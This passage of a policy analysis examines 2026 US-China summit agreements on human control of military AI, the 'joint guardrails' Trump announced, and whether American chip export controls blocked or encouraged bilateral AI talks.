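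VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because a missile strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. The agreement covers more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but has a weaker basis, because the two governments have not published a common wording.

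Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). His public position had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails, but neither country had yet changed its practice.

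The American and Chinese accounts of the two autumn summits differ as follows.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a term the White House says both sides adopted | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Where it belongs | An outcome of the September summit | Part of the trade talks, led by He and Bessent |
| Next session | By November | In November, or before the end of the month |
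| Military use | A person must be involved | AI in general must stay under human control |
| New rules | Joint guardrails, still undefined | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |

The dialogue's position within trade talks matters most. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites the commerce ministry as saying that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent set it up within the existing trade consultations and had already held the first session. China can therefore raise chips with the same American official who discusses safety. The arrangement also ties the AI talks to a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027.

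The Chinese version is broad enough to include what Bessent described about military use, but does not confirm his account. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but gives no specific rule for armed forces.

Trump favored direct talks but still resisted a broad forum. At the summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that week, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Nine months earlier, both countries had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. They have been more willing to make loose promises to each other than to sign texts that other countries helped write.

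### Whether chip controls blocked the talks

Some talks with China took place after allies had agreed on controls, which rules out the strongest version of the common claim that the controls closed off talks. The opposite claim, that the controls gave China a reason to talk, is also common.

| Date | American chip policy | Talks with China on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tightens the controls of 2022 | The leaders agree to talks four weeks later |
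| May 2024 | Controls remain | Officials meet in Geneva |
| December 2024 | Tightens again | The Geneva talks do not resume |
| December 2025 | Announces H200 sales | The leaders discuss AI in May and September 2026 |
| 16 November 2026 | Restricts remote access to advanced chips | The leaders discuss AI three days later |

In the last case, the new rules restricted Chinese organisations' ability to rent computing power in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still went to the airport to greet Trump. The sharpest break in related talks came in July 2024, when China suspended its discussions with the United States on nuclear arms control. It blamed American arms sales to Taiwan rather than chip restrictions.

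The weaker claim that the export controls have kept the talks shallow is more plausible. China protested against the controls in Geneva, and Chinese observers in Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* still see further progress as depending on tensions over advanced chips and export controls. But in VOA's report on the incident channel, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That explanation would hold even without the controls.

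Some evidence also suggests that the controls encouraged Beijing to talk. In May 2026, CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* that China was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop a "spiral" of further controls and sees Trump as its best hope. These judgments explain why Xi wants good relations with Trump, but they do not show that he would accept limits on Chinese AI in return for chips. Talks about safety may simply be an easy way to keep the relationship friendly. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators instead say Washington asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead.

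If the United States wanted to trade chips for restraint, it would need to offer something China values. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, so permission to buy more may be worth little. Newer chips would be worth more, but Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only older ones. Chipmaking machines would probably be worth even more, but Washington would need Dutch and Japanese consent to offer them. Dutch and Japanese companies would welcome the sales, so the allies might be less of an obstacle than Congress. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January, so Trump could end up offering a concession he cannot be sure of delivering.
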